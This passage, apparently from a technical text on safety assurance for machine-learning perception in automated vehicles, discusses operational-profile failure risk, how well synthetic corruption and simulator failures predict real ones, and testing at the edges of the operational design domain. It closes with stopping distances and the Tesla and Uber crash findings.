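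Suppose a generator finds a region where the network fails 80% of the time, and one in 100,000 of the system's inputs falls in that region. The region contributes 0.00001 × 0.8 = 0.000008 to the failure probability. How much this contribution matters depends on the error rate on the other inputs.

| Error rate on ordinary inputs | Total failure probability | Share due to the region |
|---|---|---|
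| 0.001 | 0.001008 | 0.8% |
| 0.0001 | 0.000108 | 7% |
| 0.00001 | 0.000018 | 44% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 89% |

In the first row, the team would gain more by cutting ordinary errors by 1% than by repairing the region completely. In the last row, the region contributes eight times as much as all ordinary inputs together. So a rare failure matters more when the network makes fewer ordinary errors. SMIRK's detector is allowed to miss 7% of pedestrians, an error rate far higher than the one in the first row. For a detector like that, the argument is strong as long as all failures count equally.

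However, the argument gives little support to the validity filters, because they measure resemblance to the training data, while the formula uses the probability that an input occurs in use. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two often differ. Developers tend to collect similar numbers of training examples for each class, although some classes occur far more often than others in use. The operational profile also changes after deployment. Children absent from SMIRK's training pictures may be common on a road near a school, and a filter that discards images of them as out-of-distribution does not account for that probability.

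That probability is also hardest to estimate for unfamiliar inputs. If a region never appears in 100,000 independent recordings from actual use, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3 in 100,000, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 reviewed pictures. With an 80% failure rate, the region could add up to about 0.000024 to the overall failure probability. To show that it adds less than 0.000001, the team would need about 2.4 million independent recordings with no cases, and successive frames from one drive are far from independent.

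How often a car reaches the region also depends on what counts as one input. At ten frames a second, one frame in 100,000 comes up about every three hours of driving. If each input is a whole encounter with a pedestrian, a car might go many years without reaching the region. A fleet would reach it sooner, because a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulate about 42,000 years of driving in a year. Together they would encounter a bug roughly eight times a year even if it appeared only once in 5,000 years of driving.

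Drawing tests from the operational profile is also a poor way to find rare regions. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of testing an automated vehicle. One draws driving situations at random from the profile, and the other divides the operational design domain into kinds of situation and tests each kind separately. The paper assumes a single failure region, which testers repair completely once a test hits it. If the region contributes q to the failure probability, then after t random tests the expected failure probability is q(1 − q)^t.

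For the region above, q is 0.000008, and 1,000 random tests have a 0.8% chance of finding a failure. Now suppose the team divides the domain into 100 kinds of situation, one of which is this region, and runs ten tests on each. The chance that all ten tests in the region pass is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. In general, testing each kind separately is more likely to find the failure than random testing when the system meets the failing kind much less often than once in n situations, where n is the number of kinds, and less likely when the system meets it much more often.

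A team can list only the regions that someone has thought of. A test generator can find others, and the team can then use the operational profile to estimate how much they matter, unless a filter has already deleted the failures found there.

### Severity, and inputs that someone chooses

The formula so far counts every wrong output equally. To turn it into a measure of risk, the team can multiply each term by the harm C(x) that follows from the failure:

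Risk = Σ Op(x) · F(x) · C(x).

In the first row of the table, ordinary errors occur at a rate of 0.001 and the region accounts for 0.8% of failures. Suppose only one ordinary error in 1,000 leads to an injury, because most last for a single frame or concern a distant object, while half the failures in the region do. Ordinary errors then cause 0.000001 injuries per input and the region causes 0.000004, so the region is responsible for under 1% of the failures but 80% of the injuries. Defining failure more narrowly from the start gives the same result. Zhao and colleagues leave the definition open in their 2025 model, so an assessor can count crashes, near-misses or occasions when a person had to take over. Either way, a team cannot call a failure negligible until it has estimated the harm as well as the probability.

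Attackers are an exception to this argument. Zhao and colleagues leave them out of their 2021 proposal because it is hard to describe an attacker's behaviour as a probability distribution over inputs. An attacker looks for inputs on which the network fails, so a region that normal traffic produces once in 100,000 inputs can appear whenever the attacker chooses. If one input in a million comes from an attacker who succeeds 80% of the time, the attacks add 0.0000008 to the failure probability, nearly as much as all the ordinary errors in the last row of the table.

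The attacker still has to get the input in front of the camera. Adding faint noise to every pixel requires access to the image inside the car, but anyone with a printer can put a pattern on a jacket or a sign. Generators such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz search for failures much as an attacker would, so their results are plausible examples of what an attacker with a copy of the network could find. Before a team discards these failures as too rare to matter, it needs to show that nobody could put such a picture in front of the camera on purpose.

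## Whether failures on artificial inputs predict failures on real ones

The argument from probability of use covers only the inputs on which the network was seen to fail. Researchers who call neural networks brittle reply that a failure on a strange picture matters even if that picture never occurs in use, because the failure exposes a shortcut, a rule that gave the right answers on the training data for the wrong reason. They say the same rule will also fail on pictures that real cameras record.

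Experiments can check this claim. Let A stand for a failure on an artificial version of some condition, such as fog drawn by software, and R for a failure on the real version. The claim holds if

P(R | A) > P(R | not A),

which means that real failures are more common among conditions that fail the artificial test than among those that pass it. If the two probabilities are equal, the artificial test gives no information about real use. Few studies measure both. Most ask a weaker question, whether the networks that do best on artificial pictures also do best on real ones.

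### Texture as a shortcut

A shortcut can form whenever two features go together in the training data. Nearly every photograph of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a network can reduce its training error by learning either. If it learns the fur, it will still do well on new photographs, so an ordinary test set won't reveal the problem. A line drawing will, because it keeps the shape but not the fur, so people recognise the cat and a network that relies on fur does not.

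Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) ran this test on a large scale in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, so the researchers gathered 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. People made these pictures for their own purposes, and no test generator altered them. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

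The researchers then added artificially altered pictures to the training data so that the network would rely less on natural textures. One method, style transfer, repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork. Another, AugMix, combines simple random edits. A third, DeepAugment, passes each photograph through an image-processing network whose internal values the researchers have changed.

| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
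|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| First trained on about ten times as much labelled data | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| With speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| With style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| With AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 53.2% |

AugMix and DeepAugment together reduced the error on renditions by almost 11 percentage points and barely changed the error on photographs. This fits the shortcut explanation, since the improvement came on the pictures where texture is misleading. But the network still got more than half of the renditions wrong, so texture is at most part of the problem.

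The same methods helped little with images of shop fronts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 Google Street View pictures of businesses in the United States, Canada and Mexico, then tested them on pictures from France. Error rates roughly doubled, whichever image alteration they had used in training. French shop fronts have different architecture, and adding noise to images or repainting them doesn't reproduce that difference. So a generator that alters pixels may expose a network's dependence on texture but miss failures that would occur in a new country.

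A single failure also can't show which rule the network has learned. To find out, testers have to change one feature and keep everything else the same. *Fail2Drive* (2026) does this for driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Each altered route has an ordinary counterpart at the same place with the same traffic, so any drop in performance comes from the alteration. The researchers don't claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. For the man in reflective bands, the equivalent test is to show the detector the same man in the same place with and without the bands. If it misses him only when he wears them, the team has good reason to expect trouble detecting other people who wear them.

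### Lohn's argument for measuring performance outside the distribution

Lohn doubts both halves of the usual charge of brittleness, that networks work well within their bounds and break readily outside them.

Lohn compares the performance of image classifiers within the bounds with the failure rates that safety standards allow. In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers got fewer than 90% of pictures right with one guess, and fewer than 99% with five. The most lenient aviation level for which Lohn gives a number allows about one failure in 1,000 hours. A network that processes ten pictures a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need an error rate of about 3 in 100 million to meet that level. Even an error rate of 1% is more than 300,000 times too high. This comparison is harsh, because a single wrong frame seldom causes an accident and a system can be more reliable than its parts, for instance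 if it also uses radar. Still, a gain of a few percentage points since 2020 would not close the gap.

Lohn degraded 1,000 ImageNet pictures in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and covered patches, each at ten strengths, and ran five networks on them without retraining. Accuracy fell gradually under some degradations and suddenly under others. All five networks did worse with many small covered patches than with one large patch of the same total area. Two networks were fairly stable when the brightness changed, and two others when Lohn added noise. A failure found on one network under one degradation is therefore weak evidence about another network or another degradation.

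Whether failures on very dark pictures predict failures at dusk also depends on how accuracy changes as pictures get darker. If accuracy falls gradually, the network will also make some extra errors on the moderately dark pictures that cars' cameras take at dusk, but if accuracy stays level and then collapses, failures on very dark pictures don't predict errors at dusk. A generator that stops when the output becomes wrong shows only the point of failure, so testers have to measure accuracy at the darkness levels in between.

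Lohn's table of speech recognition results includes a direct comparison of artificial and real conditions. It gives the share of words in noisy recordings that human listeners and Deep Speech 2, a 2015 system, got wrong.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real noise | 21.59% | 11.84% | 9.75 points |
| Simulated noise | 42.55% | 31.33% | 11.22 points |

The system's error rate was twice as high in simulated noise as in real noise. Simulated noise was also harder for people, though, and the system trailed them by about the same margin in both cases. In this one dataset, at least, the artificial test greatly overestimated the system's errors in real noise but gave a fair estimate of how far it fell short of people.

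Lohn concludes that certifiers have to measure how a system performs on out-of-distribution inputs, because detecting such inputs doesn't show how well the network will handle them. Some systems also have no fallback when they detect one. For example, a car without a steering wheel cannot hand control to a sleeping passenger. Lohn suggests rough levels of unfamiliarity, from "in-distribution" to "very far OOD". Certifiers would estimate how often the system will meet each level and set a required performance for it. Lohn would test the system at each level on real samples and perhaps add artificial ones, which is safe only if results on the artificial samples carry over to real inputs.

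### Corruption benchmarks and natural photographs

ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) is the usual source of artificial test images for image classifiers. It applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions to check whether resistance to changes like these carries over to unaltered photographs.

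The comparison needs a correction, because networks that do well on ordinary photographs tend to do well on everything. Suppose one network falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs to 75% on an unfamiliar set, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second network scores higher on the unfamiliar set but loses 14 points instead of five. Taori and colleagues therefore measure what they call effective robustness:

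ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The accuracy of network f is acc₁ on the ordinary test set and acc₂ on the unfamiliar one. The function β gives the expected accuracy on the unfamiliar set for a given acc₁, based on a line fitted to 78 standard networks. A positive ρ means that the network is more accurate on the unfamiliar set than expected.

The study's main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the study, and others collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks the correlation was close to zero, at −0.05. Some corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors, but networks trained on images with brightness changes or blur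 gained no substantial effective robustness on new photographs.

Another of their tests used ImageNet-A, whose makers selected natural photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to random guessing on it. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A test generator also selects inputs that one particular network gets wrong, so some of the failures it finds may disappear in the next version without anyone working on them.

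Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the general conclusion that robustness to artificial changes does not predict robustness to natural ones. They cite an estimate that bias in how ImageNetV2 was collected explains most of the drop in accuracy on it, and that the drop shrinks from 11–14 points to 3.6 without the bias. If that is right, ImageNetV2 contains little real change on which to test the prediction. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and report that results on artificial blur track results on real blur. Taori and colleagues also examined the renditions, and agree that a network trained with AugMix and DeepAugment beats its expected accuracy there by 11.2 points. The two groups' data are compatible. Results on artificial changes to texture and sharpness predicted how networks handled similar natural changes, but not how they handled photos from a new country or a new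 round of collection.

Road scenes in bad weather fall between these cases, since fog both blurs a picture and hides things. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared networks that label every pixel of a street picture as road, car, person and so on. All were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures. The researchers scored each network on Cityscapes pictures with medium-strength artificial corruptions, and on real pictures of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

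| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion Agnihotri and colleagues draw from the average, that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. The correlations use raw scores, so they include the general advantage of better networks that Taori and colleagues removed. Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the scene, predicted performance in real fog about twice as well as artificial fog did, so physical resemblance is probably not what drives the correlation. A correlation also can only rank networks, so every network could fail far more often in real fog than in artificial fog without changing the ranking.

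The raw correlation may be enough for a developer choosing between two networks. But Taori and colleagues found that a team learns little more from artificial pictures if it already knows how its network does on ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have repeated their correction on driving pictures in bad weather, and doing so would settle much of the disagreement.

Other recent results are smaller and mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 retrained on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and synthetic pictures with gradual changes improved on a real dataset with similar changes and did only slightly worse on ImageNet. It also reports that the ranking of networks can change with the strength of a corruption, so averaging over strengths hides which network is better in light fog and which in heavy fog. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares image classifiers that learned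 in different ways. Their ranking on natural photographs did not hold on ImageNet-C, where the network trained from scratch beat the ones trained to copy another network's attention patterns. That comparison includes only one network trained from scratch and one fine-tuned network.

Training has also changed since 2020, and many classifiers now learn from huge collections of web images. The older benchmarks contain images unlike those in ImageNet, but those images may resemble ones on the web. *LAION-C* (2025) therefore introduces new artificial distortions for these networks. Its premise, which Lohn argued for in 2020, is that only tests on out-of-distribution data can reliably measure how a network performs on such data.

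Networks trained on larger collections of data are still sensitive to simple alterations. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They found that the models were generally not robust to nine common kinds of alteration, including compression and changes of brightness, and that the programs using the numbers became less accurate. Phones and websites compress pictures with the same software a tester would use, so failures on compressed test pictures are also failures on real inputs.

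### Simulated and physical cars

When a neural network steers a car, each steering error changes the next camera image, so small errors can add up until the car leaves the road, or cancel out. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a one-sixteenth-scale real car on an 11-metre track with a simulation of both. They tested three lane-keeping networks under 19 image corruptions at five strengths (285 settings), driving one lap per setting on each track. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the track, even briefly.

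In 58% of the settings, the simulated and real cars failed equally severely or neither failed. The failure was worse on the real car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%. We can also use the counts to estimate the two probabilities in the brittleness claim. Two of the published tables differ by a couple of runs, so the figures are approximate.

| | Real car failed | Real car did not fail |
|---|---|---|
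| Simulated car failed | 181 | 18 |
| Simulated car did not fail | 25 | 61 |

The real car failed in about 91% of the settings where the simulated car had failed, and in 29% of the others. This large gap is the best direct support among these studies for the claim that failures on artificial inputs predict real ones. The simulated and real cars had the same outcome in 85% of settings, but the real car failed so often that always predicting failure would have been right in 72%.

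Two features of the design limit what the result shows. First, the researchers trained a separate copy of each network for the simulator and for the real car, on laps they had driven by hand in each setting. The two copies had different weights, so the experiment could not test whether a failure in one trained network carries over from simulation to the real world. Second, the corruptions were artificial in both settings. Software added fog to the real car's camera images as it drove, and nobody drove the car through real fog. The experiment therefore shows that artificial fog makes a real car fail much as it makes a simulated one fail.

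The simulated and real results differed most under changes of contrast, brightness and colour saturation, where the simulated cars failed in 27 of 45 settings and the real ones in 38. Under compression and other losses of resolution, the simulated cars failed slightly more often than the real ones, in 15 settings compared with 10.

Adversarial attacks, unlike the corruptions as a whole, caused more failures in simulation than on real cars. Stocco and colleagues computed a pattern to push the steering to one side and added it to every camera picture. The simulated cars failed in 32 of 36 settings and the real ones in 22, and no attack was worse on the real car, so simulation exaggerated the security problem for this attack. The researchers suggest that real pictures contain more random variation, which disrupts the pattern. Riccio and Tonella argue that generators such as DeepXplore and DLFuzz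 are more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because cameras seldom produce the kind of pictures these tools generate unless they malfunction.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, removed one weakness of the earlier study by using the same camera network, trained on 50 real laps, in every kind of test. They also tested a second driving system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor instead of a camera. They added two set-ups between the simulator and the real track. In one, the real car drove while its driving system received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the system received real sensor data with simulated obstacles drawn in. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit something or left its lane.

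| Driving system and course | Real track | Simulator | Real car, simulated data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
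| Depth sensor, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The simulator agreed with the real track only where no car failed. In one of the other three rows it showed failures that did not happen on the track, and in two it missed failures that did.

On the hard course, the simulator produced the kind of false alarm that critics of test generators describe. The camera network drove off the road in the simulator but handled the real obstacles perfectly. It had learned only from real pictures, so every simulated picture was out-of-distribution for it. In the new room, the network failed every time in reality, but testing in the simulated version did not reveal this. The room had a different floor, narrower lane markings and no centre line, and it was out-of-distribution in reality too. The researchers think the simulator's unchanging visuals hid the difference.

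The depth-sensor system failed on the hard course because of perception errors. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. The simulated sensor data had been too clean to produce these errors.

Mixed reality reproduced the real failure rate in every row. The samples are tiny, and the drawn-in obstacles copied real ones that stood on the same track, so the result doesn't show that failures on strange generated objects would transfer as well. It does suggest that testers should start from recorded camera pictures and alter as little as possible, so that the rest of each picture keeps the properties of the real sensor. SMIRK's developers built and tested it in a simulator, so its failures are evidence only about the simulated brake until someone repeats them with a real camera.

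Better simulators may help, but the research has not yet shown which improvements matter. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 61 report measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those do not establish that a given difference changes a test's verdict. More photorealistic images may therefore not make verdicts more reliable, and a team can find out only by repeating some of its tests on a real vehicle.

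Physical tests are slow, so the team has to choose which ones to repeat. It can resolve one clear suspicion, such as the reflective bands, in a night with a dummy on a test track, as the IIHS did. When there are hundreds of settings, Stocco and colleagues propose using the network's uncertainty in the simulator to choose among them. They run the network many times on the same picture, switching off a random set of its neurons each time, and measure how much the steering angle varies.

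They applied this to the 86 settings that the simulated car had passed and repeated only the 42 with uncertainty above the median, which saved 44 physical tests. Those 42 settings contained 21 of the 25 real failures, so half of the chosen tests found a failure, compared with 29% if they had run all 86. Stocco and colleagues report that the method missed 5% of severe failures, but they divide by all 86 settings. The real car left the track for good in 21 of those settings, and the method missed four of the 21, or 19%.

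## Failures at the edge of the operational design domain

A team that can repeat only a few of its simulated tests on a real vehicle has good reason to choose those near the limits of the ODD. Failures beyond a limit can matter for safety even though nobody intended the system to work there, because a car can drive past the limit without anyone noticing, and it needs time to stop even when the runtime monitor detects this at once.

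### Attributes with limits

An ODD helps testers only if they can tell whether a situation lies inside it. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing the ODDs of automated road vehicles, therefore divides the domain into attributes under three headings. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road type, lanes and junctions. Environmental conditions cover weather, light and airborne particles such as fog, smoke and dust. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. Developers then state which values they permit, using numbers where they can, such as millimetres of rain per hour. For example, SMIRK's asphalt road is scenery, its clear daytime weather is an environmental condition, and its limits of 70 km/h and one pedestrian apply to dynamic elements.

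*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives the example of a network that has to find the runway in a camera image as an aircraft lands. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, descend at an angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and stay within 4 degrees of the approach path on either side. Its roll, pitch and yaw must also stay within set ranges. The runway must have its usual markings and be fully visible in clear daylight, without fog or rain.

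The researchers started from an existing collection of 12,212 synthetic pictures made for this task, of which only 64% lay inside the six ranges. They removed the others, set aside some of the remaining pictures for validation, and trained the network on 6,410 pictures of 22 runways. Dividing each range into five steps gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, more than twice the number of training pictures, so most combinations inside the ODD have no training example.

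The limits were also a poor guide to where the network fails. A check of the six ranges rejected about a fifth of the 2,212 test pictures. The network made an error on 22% of the rejected pictures and on 20% of the others, although all its training pictures came from inside the ranges. Many of the rejected pictures may be only just outside the ranges, so these results don't show that the network would perform well far from the approach path.

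The edge of the ODD differs from the edge of the training data because developers set the ODD according to what the vehicle should be able to do, while the training data depend on what someone managed to record or simulate. Hodge and colleagues point out that data from the boundaries of an ODD are expensive to collect and sometimes impossible to get. For example, developers cannot arrange for fog of exactly the permitted density. Records can also lack some of the attributes that define the ODD. The runway pictures came with the aircraft's position and angles but no information about weather or light, so the researchers could not check that part of the ODD.

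Training data can also include inputs from outside the ODD. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) requires that a runtime monitor accept as familiar only inputs inside the ODD. If the developers exclude snow from the ODD, the monitor must reject pictures of snow. A monitor that measures resemblance to the training data will accept them if that data contains snow, and the runway collection shows how easily such pictures get in.

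### How a deployed system leaves its training data

Hodge and colleagues list the ways a deployed system can come to receive inputs unlike its training data. The runway experiment gives a rough idea of what a validity filter would do with tests that imitate such inputs. One of its runtime monitors measures each picture's brightness, saturation, variation in pixel values and number of edges, and rejects the picture if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures. A team could use the same check as a validity filter. The researchers ran it on the test pictures with five kinds of artificial damage.

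A camera may go out of focus, or its mounting may wear and start to vibrate. The ODD attributes describe the road, the weather and the traffic, so a car with a faulty camera on a clear day is still inside its ODD. The check rejected nearly every picture with added noise, even at the mildest of three strengths, where the network was wrong on 32% of them. But when pictures were altered to look as if the camera were behind frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% at the middle strength, and the check accepted about 85% of those failures. A filter may therefore keep the tests for one sensor fault and discard those for another.

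Weather can be worse than the developers planned for, and a filter will usually discard tests of those conditions. The check on the runway pictures rejected almost all the pictures with thick fog, including almost all the failures.

Some situations are scarce in the training data because they are rare, or because recording them would be dangerous or too expensive. A filter that averages over the whole image will probably keep a test in which the unusual thing is small, like the child on SMIRK's country road, but discard one in which the lighting is unusual, such as a low sun straight ahead.

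People also use systems in places they weren't designed for. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for American roads and imported to Britain, where the weather, vehicles and road layout differ. A car may also leave its planned conditions on an ordinary trip, for instance if a closed bridge sends it through a tunnel. A filter that measures resemblance will often keep tests of these situations, because one European street looks much like another, so testers would see the failures. But a runtime monitor that measures resemblance would not detect that the car had left the permitted area. Cheng and colleagues think that a standard OOD detector is unlikely to tell Munich from another German city. The change of place can still matter, as it did for the French shop fronts, so the car would need some other check, such as comparing its satellite position with a map.

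New kinds of object, such as electric scooters, also appear on streets. A filter will probably keep a street scene that includes a scooter, for the same reason that it keeps the child. But if the network classifies close-up pictures of single objects, the scooter fills the frame, and the filter may well discard the picture. The picture is also invalid if none of the network's labels fits it, though a car still has to avoid the scooter.

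Filters trained on the training data tend to remove tests of weather, light and airborne particles, which an operational design domain can limit with numbers. They therefore delete many of the tests closest to the stated limits, so the team cannot check whether those limits are in the right place.

### Finding where failures start

Testers can check a limit by varying one attribute and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a driver assistance system's ODD permits fog as long as visibility is at least 200 metres. Zhao and colleagues would call "a pedestrian crosses in fog, visibility 50 to 400 metres" a logical scenario, because it gives a range. Each test run is a concrete scenario, with a single value for each attribute.

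The testers start with scenes in clear air that the network handles correctly. They then produce each scene again at visibilities of, say, 400, 300, 200, 150, 100 and 50 metres, so that the series covers both sides of the limit. Visibility has a physical definition that makes this possible. It is the distance V at which a dark object keeps 5% of its contrast against the sky, and at any other distance d the share of contrast left is

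C(d) = 0.05^(d/V).

A pedestrian 50 metres ahead keeps 47% of their contrast when visibility is 200 metres, 22% when it is 100 metres, and 5% when it is 50 metres. At each visibility level, the testers record the share of scenes in which the network fails. They then compare the visibility at which this share becomes too high to tolerate with the lowest visibility allowed by the operational design domain.

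If the share becomes too high at 300 metres of visibility, the network fails inside the ODD, and the team has to improve the network or narrow the ODD. If it becomes too high only at 150 metres, the system has a 50-metre margin beyond the limit. The testers don't need a validity filter to judge whether a picture is inside the domain, because they set the visibility themselves, but they still have to check that the software drew the fog properly.

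The runway experiment includes a simple version of this procedure, with fog at three strengths. The table also shows what the image check described above would remove if used as a validity filter.

| Fog | Pictures with an error | All pictures removed | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19% | 20% |
| Light | 24.2% | 40% | 37% |
| Medium | 26.1% | 79% | 76% |
| Heavy | 29.3% | 95% | 96% |

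The error rate rises gradually, by nine points in all, so the team can't say where failures start until it decides how many it can tolerate. With noise, by contrast, the error rate is 32% at the mildest strength, 60% at the middle one and 82% at the strongest. The share of pictures the check removes rises much faster than the network's error rate. In heavy fog, the check would remove 95% of the pictures, although the network is still right on 71%.

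These figures have two limitations as a test of the edge of the ODD. The three fog strengths are software settings with no stated visibility in metres, so they can't be compared with a visibility limit in an ODD. The network also gets a fifth of the pictures wrong even without fog, partly because the researchers count a runway as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

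Performance in artificial fog was also a weak predictor of performance in real fog in the comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues, so a team should use real recordings to confirm the point at which failures start. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer first sell the cameras and other sensors as part of a driver assistance feature, and later upgrade the cars to automated driving within a restricted ODD. Because owners use driver assistance in all sorts of conditions, the early recordings include natural examples from outside the ODD.

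Varying one attribute at a time misses failures that need a combination, such as moderate fog and a wet road at dusk. Testing every combination of six attributes at ten steps each would take a million runs per scene. Zhao and colleagues also note that the step size is arbitrary and that a failure can lie between two steps. Testers can instead use a tool built to search for the edge, such as DeepJanus, one of the generators that Riccio and Tonella compared.

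DeepJanus searches for pairs of very similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. It represents both roads and digits as lines controlled by a series of points. For roads, the search starts with pairs that differ slightly and moves their points at random. It favours pairs that are close to the boundary between success and failure, contain two nearly identical roads, and differ from the pairs already stored. The stored pairs mark the boundary beyond which the system misbehaves.

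Riccio and Tonella tested a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator, searching for roads at the boundary between those it could handle and those where it failed. When the network was well trained, almost all the boundary roads were unrealistic and broke civil engineering rules. When it was poorly trained, many were roads that somebody might build. A search will find a failing road for either version, so the two should be compared by where the boundary lies relative to the operational design domain.

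The team can also learn more about an ODD limit from a pair than from a single failure. If both members lie inside the limit, the network has a defect that users will encounter. If both lie far outside, the system has some margin. If the pair straddles the limit, there is no margin at that point, and a small error in measuring fog would put the car in conditions where the network fails. A validity filter can spoil this evidence by deleting only one member, so a team that uses a filter should accept or reject each pair as a whole.

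### Stopping after a perfect warning

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when it enters a bank of fog outside its ODD. Its runtime monitor is perfect, meaning that it never misses fog and never rejects a clear picture, but it takes one second to decide. The car then brakes gently at 3 m/s². It needs 25/3 ≈ 8.3 seconds to stop, and the distance it covers in the fog is

D = vt + v²/2a = 25 × 1 + 25²/(2 × 3) ≈ 129 metres.

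The car is outside its ODD for more than nine seconds even though the monitor works as intended. Braking hard at 8 m/s² would shorten the distance to about 64 metres but increase the risk that a car behind hits it. Each further second the monitor takes adds 25 metres.

If the fog thickens gradually, the monitor can act before visibility falls below the limit. Suppose visibility falls by one metre for every two metres of road. The car then loses about 65 metres of visibility while it stops, so if the limit is 200 metres, the monitor has to act when visibility is 265 metres. A sudden fog bank gives no such warning. Landing aircraft have a harder problem because they cannot stop in the air. The runway detector's ODD extends to 148 metres from the runway, a distance that an airliner approaching at 70 metres per second covers in about two seconds.

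Failures in fog beyond the ODD limit matter if the network keeps steering while the car slows down over those 129 metres, because the car will meet those conditions on the road. The team then has to test the network at least that far outside the ODD. If the network does not keep steering, the car needs a fallback that does not use it.

Such a fallback has to steer as well as brake. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that went straight on would be about 8 metres to the side after 129 metres, outside its lane. The car could instead store the shape of the road from the last trusted pictures and follow it using motion sensors that measure speed and rotation. This works only if the stored path is always at least as long as the stopping distance, which limits the car's speed whenever its view is short. With a view of 50 metres and the same reaction time and gentle braking, the car could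 travel at no more than about 14.6 metres per second, or 52 km/h.

The fallback also has to deal with obstacles. If a vehicle has stopped 50 metres inside the fog, the car in the example hits it at about 22 metres per second when braking gently and at 15 when braking hard. A radar could prevent the crash, because fog affects it much less than a camera. If it detected the stopped vehicle from 100 metres away, hard braking would be enough. A second network on the same camera would add little protection, because fog simultaneously degrades the camera, the network and any monitor that uses the same images.

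Radar has its own errors, such as braking for a metal sign above the road, so the team must test the fallback too. The testers feed the whole system the foggy pictures that a filter would have removed. The car should stop in its lane without hitting anything, whatever the network outputs.

### Crashes outside the planned conditions

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, hit the side of a truck's trailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. Tesla had intended Autopilot for highways without cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for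 25 seconds of that time.

In 2016, the documentation put cross traffic outside the operational design domain (ODD), but nothing in the car enforced that limit. A tester who discarded a picture of a crossing trailer because it was outside the ODD would have discarded a situation the car could still encounter. The NTSB concluded that drivers can continue to misuse such systems unless the systems restrict their own operation to the conditions they were designed for. A team can therefore set aside a failure outside the ODD only if the car prevents the system from operating there.

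On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the classification changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's developers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The person at the wheel was looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brake while its own system was driving, so the car had no independent backup.

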